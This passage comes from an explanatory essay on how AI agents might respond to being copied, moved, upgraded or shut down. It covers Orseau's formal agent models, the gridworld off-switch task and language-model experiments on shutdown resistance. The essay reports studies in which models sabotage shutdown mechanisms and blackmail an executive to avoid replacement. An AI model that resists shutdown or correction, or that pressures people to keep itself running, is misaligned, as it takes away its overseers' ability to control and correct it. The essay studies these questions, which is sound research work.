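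The other thought experiment adds a delay before the deletion. If the agent agrees, the environment puts a copy in a new slot, where it receives R. The original stays in the old slot for one more step, receives 0, and then disappears. The dynamic slot-centred agent again refuses whenever R′ is greater than 0. For the copy-centred agent, Orseau derives the condition

R > R′ · (2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

Let V be the value of agreeing every time. Half the weight goes to the original, which gets nothing, and half to the new copy, which receives R and then faces the same offer again. So V = ½(R + γV), which gives V = R/(2 − γ). Refusing every time is worth R′/(1 − γ), and the condition follows from requiring the first value to be greater than the second.

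With γ = 0.9, R has to be more than 11 times R′ for the agent to move, and with γ = 0.99 more than 101 times. The thresholds are this high because of a copy that exists for a single step. If the environment had deleted the original at once, the same agent would have moved for any R greater than R′.

Most of that difference comes from how the agent weights its copies. Each time the original disappears, its half of the weight is lost instead of passing to the surviving copy, so after three rounds the survivor has only an eighth of the weight. If the weight went only to copies that will survive the next step, the value of agreeing would be R/(1 − γ), and the agent would agree whenever R is greater than R′.

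Orseau describes the equal division as arbitrary, but he needs some rule of this kind. If every copy counted in full and the number of copies doubled at each step, their combined weight would grow by a factor of 1.8 per step even with a discount factor of 0.9, and the sum would be infinite. So the agent's reluctance to be copied before deletion follows from one way of keeping the sum finite, and is little evidence of how an intelligent agent must regard its copies.

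### Agents that have to learn about copying

Ordinary AIXI does not represent slots. It learns from its history which actions have brought rewards, and Orseau shows that in both thought experiments, given a suitable history, it chooses whichever action brings more reward. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and R′ = 0.5, the copy-centred agent values agreeing to the delayed deletion at about 0.91 and refusing at 5, so it refuses, whereas AIXI agrees to the deletion.

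The reason is that AIXI learns only from the histories of survivors. Every agent that has been through the process and is still running remembers receiving R, because the originals that received 0 no longer exist. Orseau calls this "a kind of anthropic effect". Similarly, an agent that keeps surviving a danger becomes more confident that the danger isn't real.

Giving a learning agent the copy-centred value function does not solve this by itself. If the agent considers all computable environments, nothing it observes indicates that a second copy ever existed, so Orseau expects it to behave much like AIXI, though he does not prove this. If its hypotheses include only environments in which accepting the offer makes a copy and then deletes one, it behaves exactly like the copy-centred agent that knows the truth. Two agents with the same utility function and experience can therefore answer differently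 if their designers gave them different sets of hypotheses.

The static slot-centred learner can also acquire a habit. Orseau proves that if R equals R′, the agent considers many ways of numbering slots, and someone forces it to follow a fixed computable policy for a long time, it will then follow that policy forever. The agent cares only about slot 1 and counts only environments in which it has always been there. The longer it follows the policy, the fewer environments remain in which the policy will later move it out of slot 1. In some of the remaining environments, any departure from the policy would move it to another slot. Whether the agent has always teleported or always refused, it will therefore keep doing the same.

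Slots can also multiply without limit. Orseau describes an environment that copies every agent into two slots at each step and shows 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. After three steps, one agent has become eight, with histories from 000 to 111. Exactly one agent observes each possible history, so no evidence can count against the hypothesis that an agent is in this environment. The hypothesis does not affect any decision, though, because the agents' actions do not change the observations.

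The 2014 papers therefore give three answers to whether an agent would let someone move it. It may agree for any increase in reward, agree only if the increase is large enough, or refuse however large the increase is. All three agents maximise reward with unlimited computing power, so intelligence and the goal of maximising reward are not enough to determine whether an agent would agree.

Even the multi-slot paper does not model hardware. It defines an agent as a program that an oracle computer executes, and its slots have no speed, temperature or error rate. A move in this framework is a change of place, and it corresponds to the first of the six changes only if every machine works equally well.

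### What a usable prediction needs

A prediction about a particular agent and change needs at least four pieces of information. Suppose a reward-seeking agent earns 0.5 per step, and its operators plan to switch it off for three steps and install a new version that earns 0.9.

- **The utility function.** A reward-seeking agent that counts ten steps values keeping its program at 5 and the upgrade at 7 × 0.9 = 6.3, so it welcomes the upgrade. A survival agent values the same upgrade at 0 and resists it.
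- **The horizon function.** If the reward-seeking agent counts only five steps, keeping its program is worth 2.5 and the upgrade 1.8, so it resists. It begins to welcome the upgrade when it counts seven steps or more.
- **The prior.** If the agent thinks the new version may fail and earn nothing, then over ten steps it welcomes the upgrade only if the chance of success is above about 79%.
- **The set of possible replacements.** Statement 6 assumes that the only possible programs are the original code and a simpleton that earns nothing. An agent that believed this would expect the upgrade to turn it into a simpleton, and would resist whatever its operators told it.

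Changing any one of the four items alone can reverse the answer. For changes of place or hardware, the answer also depends on which copies the agent counts as its future and whether it counts time when it isn't running. Few AI developers could supply all of this information for a system they had trained.

### Tests in small artificial worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which contains the whisky task, also has an off-switch task. The agent has to walk down a corridor to a goal. On the way it crosses a tile where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. A button elsewhere in the grid disables this interruption. The designers want the agent to go to the goal without pressing the button.

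A planner that maximises reward has a reason to press the button, because pressing it raises the chance of reaching the goal from 50% to 100%. If the goal is worth 50 and each move subtracts 1, pressing the button adds 25 to the expected reward, while a detour of 4 extra moves subtracts about 4. If the detour took 30 moves, the same planner would leave the button alone.

Learning algorithms need not behave like this planner. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting as well as possible, can learn without interruptions distorting its behaviour. Sarsa, which estimates the value of what the agent actually does, must be modified first. Two programs with the same rewards can therefore learn to respond differently to the same off switch. Models of optimal agents leave out this possibility because those agents do not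 depend on a particular learning algorithm.

The whisky and off-switch tasks test something narrower than the six changes. Drinking the whisky makes the agent's actions more random but does not change its goal. The interruption ends only the current episode, and the agent starts again in the next one. The agent can also learn from many repetitions of each task, whereas a permanent replacement happens once.

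### Language models facing shutdown or replacement

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave language models a series of simple tasks on a computer and warned them that a shutdown would come before they had finished. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to, and in some conditions the rate reached 97%. The rate varied with how clear the instruction to allow the shutdown was, whether the wording suggested that the model's own survival was at stake, and where in the prompt the instruction appeared.

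Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) proposed a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, that the models were resolving a conflict between two instructions. They examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in the same environment and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they stated explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini and two OpenAI models stopped resisting. This explains their results well, but not why some models gave the task priority over an instruction not to interfere with the shutdown.

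*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to the threat of being replaced, rather than shut down in the middle of a task. In a fictional company, a model with access to email learned that an executive planned to replace it with a model that had a different goal. It also found information it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and three other models did so in about 80%. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals was enough on its own to trigger such behaviour in some models.

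The scenario left the models few other ways to pursue their goals, and they may have treated it as a story with an expected plot. Claude Opus 4 used the information in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test. This is evidence against the behaviour being only a performance for the testers, though a model's statement about its situation may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

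These experiments show that trained systems sometimes interfere with a shutdown or replacement without being told to preserve themselves. The experiments cannot confirm that the systems are reward-seeking or survival agents in Ring and Orseau's sense, because nobody knows what utility function, horizon or prior would describe them, or whether any would. A model might block a shutdown to finish its task, to preserve its own code as an end in itself, or because it imitates characters from fiction. A model that always complied would not refute the theory either, since a reward-seeking agent also complies when resisting would lower its expected reward.

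An experiment could separate some of these explanations by varying only the planned change to the model. In different runs, testers could tell the model that its operators will replace it with a version that acts identically, replace it with a version that has another goal, or pause it and restore it exactly after the task's deadline. A survival agent would resist both replacements equally. An agent that cares only about its task would accept the identical version but resist the other two changes.
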